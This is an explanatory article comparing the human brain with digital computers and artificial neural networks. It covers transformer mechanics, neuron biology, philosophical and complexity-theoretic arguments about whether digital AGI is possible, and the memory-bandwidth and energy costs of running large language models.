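# AI and the Brain: Whether They Differ in Kind, and Whether Dangerous Intelligence Needs a Brain-Like Design

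## What computers, artificial neural networks and brains are

Artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 mostly means artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that run on digital computers. The human brain is a network of living cells. Both can hold a conversation, write a computer program or prove a theorem, but researchers disagree about how much else they have in common. Some think a digital machine can never have general intelligence because its design is too unlike a brain's. Others think the design has little effect on what AI can do or how dangerous it can become. If dangerous AI requires a brain-like design, it may be far off, because nobody yet knows how to build one. Otherwise, current methods may be enough to produce it.

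A computer is a machine, and an artificial neural network is one of the many calculations it can carry out. Arguments about AI and the brain often treat the two as the same thing, but each needs to be compared with the brain separately.

### The computer

Nearly all digital computers descend from a plan that the mathematician John von Neumann wrote up in 1945, in a report on a proposed machine called EDVAC. Historians still dispute how much of the plan came from the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had designed EDVAC's predecessor. In this von Neumann architecture, one memory holds both the program and the data, coded as numbers, and a separate processor executes the program. The machine repeatedly retrieves an instruction from memory, decodes it and executes it, using a single connection to main memory and a single arithmetic unit, according to historians writing in Communications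 of the ACM.

To add two numbers, a computer's processor fetches an instruction that gives their addresses in memory. It fetches the numbers from those addresses, adds them and writes the sum back to memory. Then it fetches the next instruction. The memory does no arithmetic, and its contents stay the same until the processor writes something new. The program is also stored in memory as numbers, so the same machine can run any program that fits.

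Today's chips have greatly refined this plan. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel and small stores of fast memory close to them. But a GPU still keeps most of its numbers in separate memory and must move them to the arithmetic units to calculate with them. Moving them limits speed and energy efficiency, a problem known as the memory bottleneck.

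### The artificial neural network

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is a function such as ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero. The sum is −2, so the output is 0. If training changes only the second weight, to 1, the same inputs give a sum and an output of 4.

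Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, and running the layer means multiplying that table by a list of inputs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, Mitchell Ostrow, a computational neuroscience student at MIT, describes a network as "basically just linear algebra," with some nonlinear steps added. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error, uses a method called backpropagation to compute how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

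Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind current AI, mostly use a layout called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces its output one token at a time:

1. Software splits the text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, with information about its position in the text.
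2. An operation called attention computes how strongly each position relates to the others and mixes in information accordingly. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the numbers at "are" can draw on those at "keys". In an LLM that generates text, each position draws only on itself and on earlier positions.
3. Further layers of weights process the result at each position. Attention and these layers alternate, often dozens of times.
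4. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

The model's context window is the text it can use at any step. It holds the user's question, any documents supplied and everything the model has written so far. Attention compares positions in this text with one another. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Software usually stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them for each token, which saves time but gives the model no information beyond what is in the text.

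LLMs acquire their abilities in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a huge body of text, mostly written by people, and training adjusts the network to make the actual next token a little more probable. This is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what is in the examples. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces whole attempts at a task, such as a proof or a working program. A grader, which may be an automatic check or another model, scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

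Researchers weigh these stages differently. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs' capabilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of scientists, found that developers increasingly get their improvements from work after pretraining. Both could be right, since Byrnes is describing LLMs' capabilities as a whole and the scientists are describing recent improvements.

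After training, the developer normally fixes the weights and deploys the model with the same weights for every user. What someone tells the model during a conversation enters the context window but does not change the weights, so a new conversation starts without that information unless software has saved it and supplies it again.

### The brain

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals through branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. At rest it keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, often about −60 millivolts (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*). Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon to junctions with other neurons, called synapses.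 At most synapses, the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with use. Some changes last only 10 to 100 milliseconds and affect how a sequence of signals passes from cell to cell. Others last from minutes to days and inspired the adjustable weights of artificial networks. According to Chiel and colleagues, most artificial networks have no counterpart to the short-lived changes. They also list the shapes of neurons, the differences between individual neurons and the supporting glial cells among the things that AI designs leave out. A synapse both stores what the brain has learned and takes part in the processing, so the brain, unlike a computer, does not have to fetch the strength of a connection from a separate memory.

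The usual count of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced this number to a 2009 study of four male brains and showed that so small a sample supports only an average between about 73 and 99 billion. The one other study Goriely found used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and gave a range of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap, so the evidence supports only a range of about 61 to 99 billion.

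Synapse counts are even rougher. The review *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and about 150 trillion in total. That total is probably for the cortex rather than the whole brain. The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, or some 17 billion, and at 7,000 synapses each they would have about 120 trillion. For most comparisons, 100 trillion or somewhat more is accurate enough.

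The brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure repeated in Wang's *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (2026). It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Its neurons are slow compared with electronics. They fire about four times a second on average, although they could in theory reach 500, and a spike that arrives at a synapse releases its chemicals only about 20% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). In that article, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explained that evolution favoured the most information per unit of energy rather than the most information overall. Sharna Jamadar of Monash University and her colleagues estimated that demanding tasks use only 5% more energy than rest, so most of the 20 watts goes to keeping the brain running and regulating the body.

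### Three levels of comparison

A brain and an LLM may be alike or different depending on whether one compares their hardware, algorithms or behaviour. Hardware is what the system is physically made of. The algorithm consists of the system's architecture, which is how information flows through it, and its learning rule, which is how experience changes it. Behaviour is what the system can do.

| Level | Where a brain and an LLM agree | Where they differ |
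|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Both signal through changes in voltage. | A brain consists of living cells that store and process in the same place. An LLM runs on silicon chips with memory apart from the processor. |
| Algorithm | Both have many simple units, keep knowledge in the strengths of connections and learn by changing those strengths. | A brain has feedback loops, its own timing and lifelong learning. An LLM makes one pass per token, learns by backpropagation and then keeps its weights fixed. |
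| Behaviour | Both converse, write, program and do mathematics. | A person learns a job by doing it and acts in the physical world. An LLM draws on more text than anyone could read, and its performance is more uneven. |

A computer can run a brain-inspired algorithm on hardware that is unlike a brain. In the years after 1958, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a cat's visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details, from lines up to whole images. Convolutional neural networks, which recognise objects in pictures, use a simplified version of that scheme. When one runs on a GPU, each connection between units is a number in memory rather than a wire, and the chip fetches and multiplies it like any other number. Neuroscientists also simulate realistic spiking neurons on ordinary computers, whose hardware is just as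 unlike a brain.

Engineers have also built neuromorphic chips, whose hardware copies features of nervous systems. These chips have contributed little to current AI, whose success depends on GPUs, as *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025) points out.

A common argument holds that AI cannot learn as a brain does because it uses von Neumann machines. The premise is about hardware and the conclusion is about algorithms, so the argument also needs to show that the hardware rules out the algorithm. Similarly, an LLM that writes as well as a person has matched a behaviour, but it may have done so by quite different means.

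### A shared origin

AI and neuroscience began close together. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could compute. Their paper was the only work von Neumann cited in his 1945 report, which described the computer architecture now often contrasted with the brain. He called the machine's main components "organs" and drew its circuits in a notation based on McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. Communications of the ACM reports that in lectures from the same year, he gave neuron networks more than twice the space he gave Alan Turing's theory of computing machines.

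The 1943 model proved more useful for engineering than for biology. The science historian Matthew Cobb called it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine because nervous systems are not wired that way. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections in the brain strengthen with use, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting weights on its connections. Backpropagation, which made deeper networks practical from the 1980s on, did not come directly from neuroscience.

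The clearest break from brain-like design came in 2017 with the transformer. Until then, the leading networks for language were recurrent, meaning that they kept an internal state and updated it with each word, much as circuits in the brain hold recent events in their ongoing activity. This made training slow, because a computer had to finish processing one word before it could start the next. The transformer is not recurrent, so parallel chips can process all the positions in a training text at once. Vaswani and colleagues found that it beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and took much less time to train.

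*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter, treats this as the start of a lasting separation. It notes that attention multiplies two sets of activity, which neurons could do only awkwardly. It also notes that a transformer has no internal sense of time, so ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before answering unless it ran a separate program. It mentions renewed interest in recurrent designs, partly to save energy, though these often have little biological realism either.

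A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found that the connection between the two fields is real and growing. However, citations show what researchers read and credit, and an idea can be popular in papers for years without being built into the models people use.

### Brain-like AI, AGI and three separate questions

"Brain-like" could refer to any of the three levels. Here brain-like AI means AI that uses the brain's main learning algorithms, whatever hardware it runs on. This follows *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), in which Byrnes describes code with algorithmic ingredients similar to those behind human intelligence. His description includes code whose programmers reinvent those ingredients as well as code whose programmers copy them from the brain. The code need not simulate spikes or dendrites, and it can leave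 out whole brain regions, since some people born without a cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, hold jobs and live independently.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do, or learn to do, essentially all the intellectual work that people can. Byrnes's definition is more demanding. It requires AI that can "figure things out" and "get things done" in the way that adults and whole societies can, but toddlers, chimpanzees and the LLMs of 2024 cannot. He later gives the example of founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. A model could do very well on exams and still be far from able to do this.

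One question in this dispute is whether brains and digital AI differ in kind, and the answer may be yes for hardware and no for behaviour. Another is whether digital systems can reach AGI. A difference in kind would not settle this, because a different design may do the same job. Byrnes compares the problem to guessing in 1870 how people would fly. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from soaring birds, but they left out the flapping and added propellers, which airships already had.

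The remaining question is whether an AI system must resemble a brain to be dangerous. This is separate from the question about AGI, since a system that could never run a company might still be able to break into computer networks. People answer the three questions in different combinations. Byrnes thinks that LLMs probably won't reach AGI just by getting larger, that brain-like algorithms would reach it on ordinary silicon chips, and that the result could be catastrophic. His claim about LLMs is not, by itself, a reason to feel safe.

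## Whether a digital computer could in principle do what a brain does

The usual argument that a digital computer could match a brain has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and a person's abilities come from physical processes in the brain and the rest of the body.
2. A computer can calculate those processes as precisely as matters for what the person does.
3. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do.

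If all three hold, a digital computer with enough time and memory could be as intelligent as a person, because at worst it could calculate what a brain would do and do the same. Few people propose to build AI this way. The simulation is a thought experiment, meant only to show that being digital does not rule out intelligence.

The brain need not be a computer for a digital computer to do what a brain does, just as the atmosphere need not be one for a computer to forecast the weather. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a post on a philosophy blog about the brain, expresses doubt that any general theory of computation will apply to the brain, but sees no reason to deny that a computer model can carry out an operation that neuroscientists attribute to the visual system.

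Few scientists dispute that the brain is physical. Dualists, who hold that the mind is separate from matter, can reject the premise. But a separate mind that influenced what people say would have to make some neurons fire that would not fire under physics alone, and nobody has observed this. Most serious objections concern whether a computer can calculate what the brain does.

### What universality means

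In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, a rule fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other. As the computer scientist William Rapaport explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the tape holds the other machine's rules in coded form, and the universal machine fetches and executes them. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs a program.

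According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a definite procedure with pencil and paper. The thesis is not a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that Turing, Alonzo Church and others proposed very different precise definitions that all turned out to cover the same functions. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

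The thesis is about procedures that people follow, so it does not settle whether a computer can calculate every physical process. The argument about the brain must therefore assume that a computer can calculate physical processes, but only those that shape what people do.

Universality also takes no account of time, memory or energy. A machine that took a billion years to finish a sentence would still compute the same function as a person who took two seconds. Real computers have finite memory, so they can do only tasks that fit in it. Universality can establish at most that a computer could do the brain's work given enough time, memory and energy. How much computing a brain does, and how much of these resources a chip would need to do it, are separate questions.

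### Analog signals, chemistry and continuous time

Digital computers work with discrete symbols in discrete steps, while a neuron's voltage and the concentrations of chemicals around it vary smoothly. Turing considered this difference as an objection to thinking machines in the 1950 paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test. He conceded that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, and that a small error about the size of one impulse might make a large difference to the size of the next.

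He answered by considering a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations with smoothly turning parts. Its answer for the value of π varies a little each time. A digital computer cannot predict that answer exactly, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities such as 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. By the same reasoning, a computer only has to behave in ways that a brain might well have behaved, without reproducing the exact course of that brain's activity.

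A more technical version of the objection draws on a 1994 proof by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag. They showed that an idealised neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can, if its weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits. But a brain is too noisy to use all those digits. Heat keeps its molecules in constant random motion, and a spike often arrives at a synapse without releasing any chemicals. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen later proved that ordinary noise removes the extra power of such networks. A standard 64-bit number in a computer holds about 16 significant digits, far more than a noisy cell could preserve.

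A computer can handle time in a similar way. Suppose a neuron's membrane has a resting voltage of −60 millivolts, is now at −50, and drifts back at a rate of one tenth of the remaining gap per millisecond. After one millisecond the exact voltage is about −50.952. A computer that takes a single one-millisecond step gets −51, an error of about 0.05 millivolts. With ten steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it gets about −50.956, an error roughly ten times smaller. The programmer can keep shortening the steps until the results stop changing in any way that matters. A simulation that has to talk or catch a ball must also run fast enough to respond on time, but so must a continuous machine.

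The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too bound up with the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. But circuits that use yes-or-no logic can still represent chemistry, because strings of ones and zeros can stand for concentrations, temperatures or hormone levels. Chemists simulate reactions this way. Slow signals are also easier to simulate than fast ones. Olkowski's argument is stronger against simple models of the brain. If hormones and the state of the gut affect how people think, a simulation that includes only neurons' electrical spikes will leave out something important, and a complete one will need more computing power.

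### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer could calculate all of its physics. He developed an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas made in 1961. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the view that the mind is a kind of computer, still lists this argument among the main challenges to that view. The argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set F of mechanical rules for proving statements that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. G amounts to the claim that F does not prove G.

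Penrose supposes that F captures every method by which mathematicians establish truths, and that they could know F to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. They would then know that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so F does not capture all their methods. *Paradigms for computation* quotes his conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure."

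The weak point is the word "knowably". Mathematicians make mistakes, so the procedure in their heads may not be sound. Even if it were, it might be too complicated for anyone to check. In either case, they could be running a program without being able to see that its G is true. A computer can also prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, a mathematician has to be sure that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorem gives people no special way of knowing that. Turing had observed in 1947 that the theorems limit machines that never make mistakes but leave open how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

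Penrose also needs some physics that no Turing machine could calculate, and he looks for it in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a conventional computer can calculate whatever a quantum computer can, though often far more slowly. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be a kind of computation, but not the kind a Turing machine performs. Nobody has found a physical process, in the brain or anywhere else, that a Turing machine could not calculate.

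### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport summarizes it, they argue that the brain is a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain. They say that no mathematical model can predict a complex system's behaviour well enough, so AGI is impossible. Their reasons include that such systems depend on their whole history, not just the last step or two, and that the errors of any approximation grow exponentially.

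Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith assert a logical impossibility without proving one. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but for the brain they mostly show that existing mathematics falls short, and they cite eminent physicists who doubted that it would improve much. People before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about the mathematics of motion. Rapaport also notes that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of complex systems describes those systems as "algorithmic."

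Rapaport also asks why a perfect model would be necessary. People get by with incomplete knowledge of the world, misunderstand puns and sometimes react badly in emergencies. Human ability varies, and an AI system only has to fall within the human range. He distinguishes simulation, which gives the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulation, which also copies the steps in between. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about emulation, while many AI researchers would settle for simulation.

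Rapaport's reply seems right about AGI, and the growth of errors does not make Landgrebe and Smith's argument succeed. Two copies of the same brain might also diverge if a few molecules were out of place in one of them. A weather model that is useless for predicting rain three months ahead can still produce realistic weather for that season. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger against the hope of copying a particular person and predicting what that person will do next.

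### Replacing neurons one at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn, Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have each used some form of a thought experiment that narrows the dispute to a single neuron. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a tiny device. The device responds to the same electrical and chemical signals, sends the same signals at the same moments, and strengthens or weakens its connections just as the neuron would have. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals they would have received from the neuron, so the person talks and acts as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain consists of devices.

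Each device could contain a digital processor. One large computer could also calculate what all the devices do, if it had enough time and memory and could exchange signals with the body.

This argument assumes that the devices are possible, which is the premise about computable physics applied to one cell. But anyone who rejects the conclusion still has to name something that a cell does and no device could do. It is not enough to say only that the brain is analog or wet. Penrose can point to the uncomputable physics that he thinks operates inside neurons. Landgrebe and Smith can say that even a cell is a complex system, and Rapaport can again ask how exact the match has to be.

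### Behaviour and the giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that what a system can do doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a table. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test of an hour or less. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers.

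Nobody could build Block's table. If a conversation lasted only 100 words, and only ten words made sense at each point, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that really does hold open-ended conversations must therefore produce its answers from less stored information, by using the regularities in language and in the world. This suggests amending the premise slightly, to define intelligence by what a system can do with realistic amounts of memory and time. Block's example still shows that a good performance on a limited test may come from stored answers. The distinction matters less if the concern is what AI could do to people, because correct instructions for sabotaging a power grid would do the same harm whether they came from a table or from an expert.

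Whether such machines would have conscious experiences is a separate question. Someone could accept that the surgeon's patient would go on talking normally and still doubt that the patient felt anything by the end. Much of Olkowski's essay is about consciousness, which she places in the ancient brainstem and ties to emotion. The essay in The Transmitter on AI's break with neuroscience also separates the two questions. It gives a reason to doubt that a conventional computer could be sentient, which is that most theories of consciousness seem to assume activity that flows continuously through time. Its example is a computer whose clock is slowed to one tick a year, which raises the question of whether a conscious program would stay frozen in one feeling for the whole year. The argument for digital intelligence does not depend on whether machines could be conscious, and the rest of the discussion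 is about intelligence alone.

### Whether learning could find the program

Even if a suitable program exists, people may be unable to find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation, but claim to prove that nobody could in practice obtain a human-like program by learning from data about human behaviour.

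The claim is about tractability. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, a problem of size 100 takes more than 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Some problems are NP-hard, meaning that a tractable method for one of them would yield tractable methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbours match. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no tractable method, but nobody has proved it.

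Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, coded as a string of n ones and zeros, with something that a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed length K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 5%, and the program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer also needs only a small probability of success, subject to the same kind of limit. Her data contain no errors, a suitable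 program is sure to exist, and she may use any learning method, including any not yet invented.

The proof links her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string with a 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts the digit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. If the engineer had a tractable learning method, anyone could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that a perfect program exists, while failure after enough attempts would mean that there is almost certainly none. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be tractable, so no such learning method can exist.

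Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will go wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the problem as learning the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows almost any distribution that a computer could sample from efficiently, including ones that look like encrypted noise. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is impossible to learn. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess.

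Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to a task that machines can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine could learn to label those pictures, although networks have been doing so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others.

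The blogger Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes the same complaint about the 2024 paper's estimate that a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. The criticism of the number is sound, though Gyges unfairly treats it as the core of the argument, when the proof rests on Perfect-vs-Chance. Block's table could not cover that many situations, but a program that exploits what they have in common might still handle them. Autocorrect on a phone already does much better than chance without checking every possibility. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that their result concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that today's successes do not show that learning will keep up. But this also makes the theorem harder to apply. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results of this kind mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow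 without limit, and an AI system does not need to be fully general or handle problems of unlimited size.

Defenders of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that people who do this write down their intermediate steps, and a learner that sees the steps has a much easier task. Without the steps, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages in a secret code without the key.

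The proof puts no restriction on the learning method, so if it applied to real human behaviour, it would seem to apply to children, who learn to talk and act like the people around them within a few years. If evolution gives children a head start, that head start is an inductive bias, and engineers can build inductive biases into their systems too.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy extends the point to evolution. He argues that if no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either NP-hard problems are tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This version is less convincing than the one about children, because the theorem is about reproducing a given pattern of behaviour. A child who learns Dutch has to match the Dutch of other people, but evolution had no given pattern to match.

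None of this proves that learning from data will lead to AGI, and Guerzhoy does not say that it does. He accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases, but he knows of no proof that finding them is mathematically impossible.

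## What the separation of memory and processing limits

The argument that a digital computer could do a brain's work assumes that the computer has as much time, memory and energy as it needs. Real machines have limited amounts of all three, and they use much of their time and energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Some engineers think the time and energy this takes will keep AI from ever reaching AGI.

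### The cost of fetching a number

A GPU has two main kinds of memory. On-chip memory (SRAM) is on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, and is fast but small. Off-chip memory (DRAM) holds far more, but its contents have to travel further. For off-chip memory, AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM beside the processor. According to *More than MACs* (2025), Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM but only 50 megabytes in its main on-chip cache.

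An LLM with tens of billions of weights fits in the HBM but not in the cache, so to produce a token the chip works through the model in pieces:

1. The processor requests a block of weights from HBM.
2. The memory sends the block over wires to the on-chip memory.
3. The arithmetic units multiply each weight by an input and add up the results.
4. The next block overwrites the first, and so on to the end of the model.
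5. For the next token, the chip fetches all the blocks again.

Engineers measure the energy of these steps in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) uses figures for chips made with 7-nanometre technology: 0.1 pJ to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total, about 7 pJ to read 32 bits from a one-megabyte on-chip memory, and 7 pJ for every single bit read from ordinary DRAM. HBM needs less. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new chip to run LLMs, gives 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a recent version. For a weight that takes up one byte (8 bits), these figures work out as follows:

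| Step | Energy per weight |
|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 0.1 pJ |
| Read from a small on-chip memory | about 1.8 pJ |
| Read from HBM | about 28 pJ |
| Read from ordinary DRAM | 56 pJ |

Fetching a weight from HBM thus takes almost 300 times as much energy as using it.

Some papers give a larger ratio. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts it at about a thousand, but relies on 2014 measurements of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (pJ) to read 64 bits from DRAM. According to a summary by the chip-design company Cadence, Google engineers later found that DRAM access had become 6.3 times more efficient between 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, while on-chip memory had improved only 1.3 to 2.4 times. The DRAM gain came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gives 250 to 450 pJ for reading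 64 bits from HBM, but still about 1,300 pJ from standard memory modules.

Distance affects the energy needed to read memory within a chip too. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports that a DRAM read on a modern GPU takes only three times as much energy as a read from the large shared cache, and eight times as much as a read from the small memories next to the arithmetic units.

### One token from a 70-billion-weight model

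The same imbalance appears in time. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, on a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second from memory and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the specifications of an H100. For each token, the chip has to read every weight once and do one multiplication and one addition with it:

- Reading: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 140 billion FLOP ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 0.07 milliseconds

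With a single user, the chip generates about 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Based on the energy figures above, reading from memory takes about 1.9 joules per token, and the arithmetic takes about 0.007 joules.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. Once a block of weights is on the chip, the arithmetic units can apply it to 300 users' texts before the next block replaces it. The arithmetic then takes 300 × 0.07 = 21 milliseconds, the same time as reading the weights. The two happen at the same time, so the chip produces 300 tokens in the time it needed for one. This lowers the cost per token, but each user still waits 21 milliseconds for each one.

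Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, worked through this trade-off in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026). At the GPU rental price he used, about $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $12 on the example chip with one user and 4 cents with 300. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned that some coding services already sell the opposite trade, charging six times the price for 2.5 times the speed.

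The bottleneck mainly affects generating text. When a model reads a prompt or trains on a document, the chip can process many tokens together, so a single user's text is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

The example ignores the intermediate results that the software stores for each user's context. Users can share the weights but not these results, because their contexts differ. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 70B, an openly available model of the size in the example, needs 1.3 GB to store the results for a context of about 4,000 tokens. At that rate, 300 users would need 390 GB, but an H100 holding 70 GB of weights has only 10 GB left.

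Developers therefore spread a model over several chips. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them, enough for the weights and all 300 contexts. They could do the arithmetic for one step in under 3 milliseconds, but would take about 17 milliseconds to read the 460 GB of weights and contexts. For long conversations, reading the contexts becomes the bottleneck.

This has changed how models are designed. GPT-3, from 2020, would need 19.3 GB for the same length of context. Later models store less because parts of the attention mechanism share their stored results, and some models also compress them. Patel and Singh see this as a series of design changes driven by hardware, each of which reduced memory traffic but made the model more complicated.

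Many recent models also use only some of their weights for any one token. If a model uses an eighth of them, it needs about eight times as many users, or 2,400, to make full use of each read, because different users need different parts. Pope said that operators typically use two or three times the number this kind of estimate gives.

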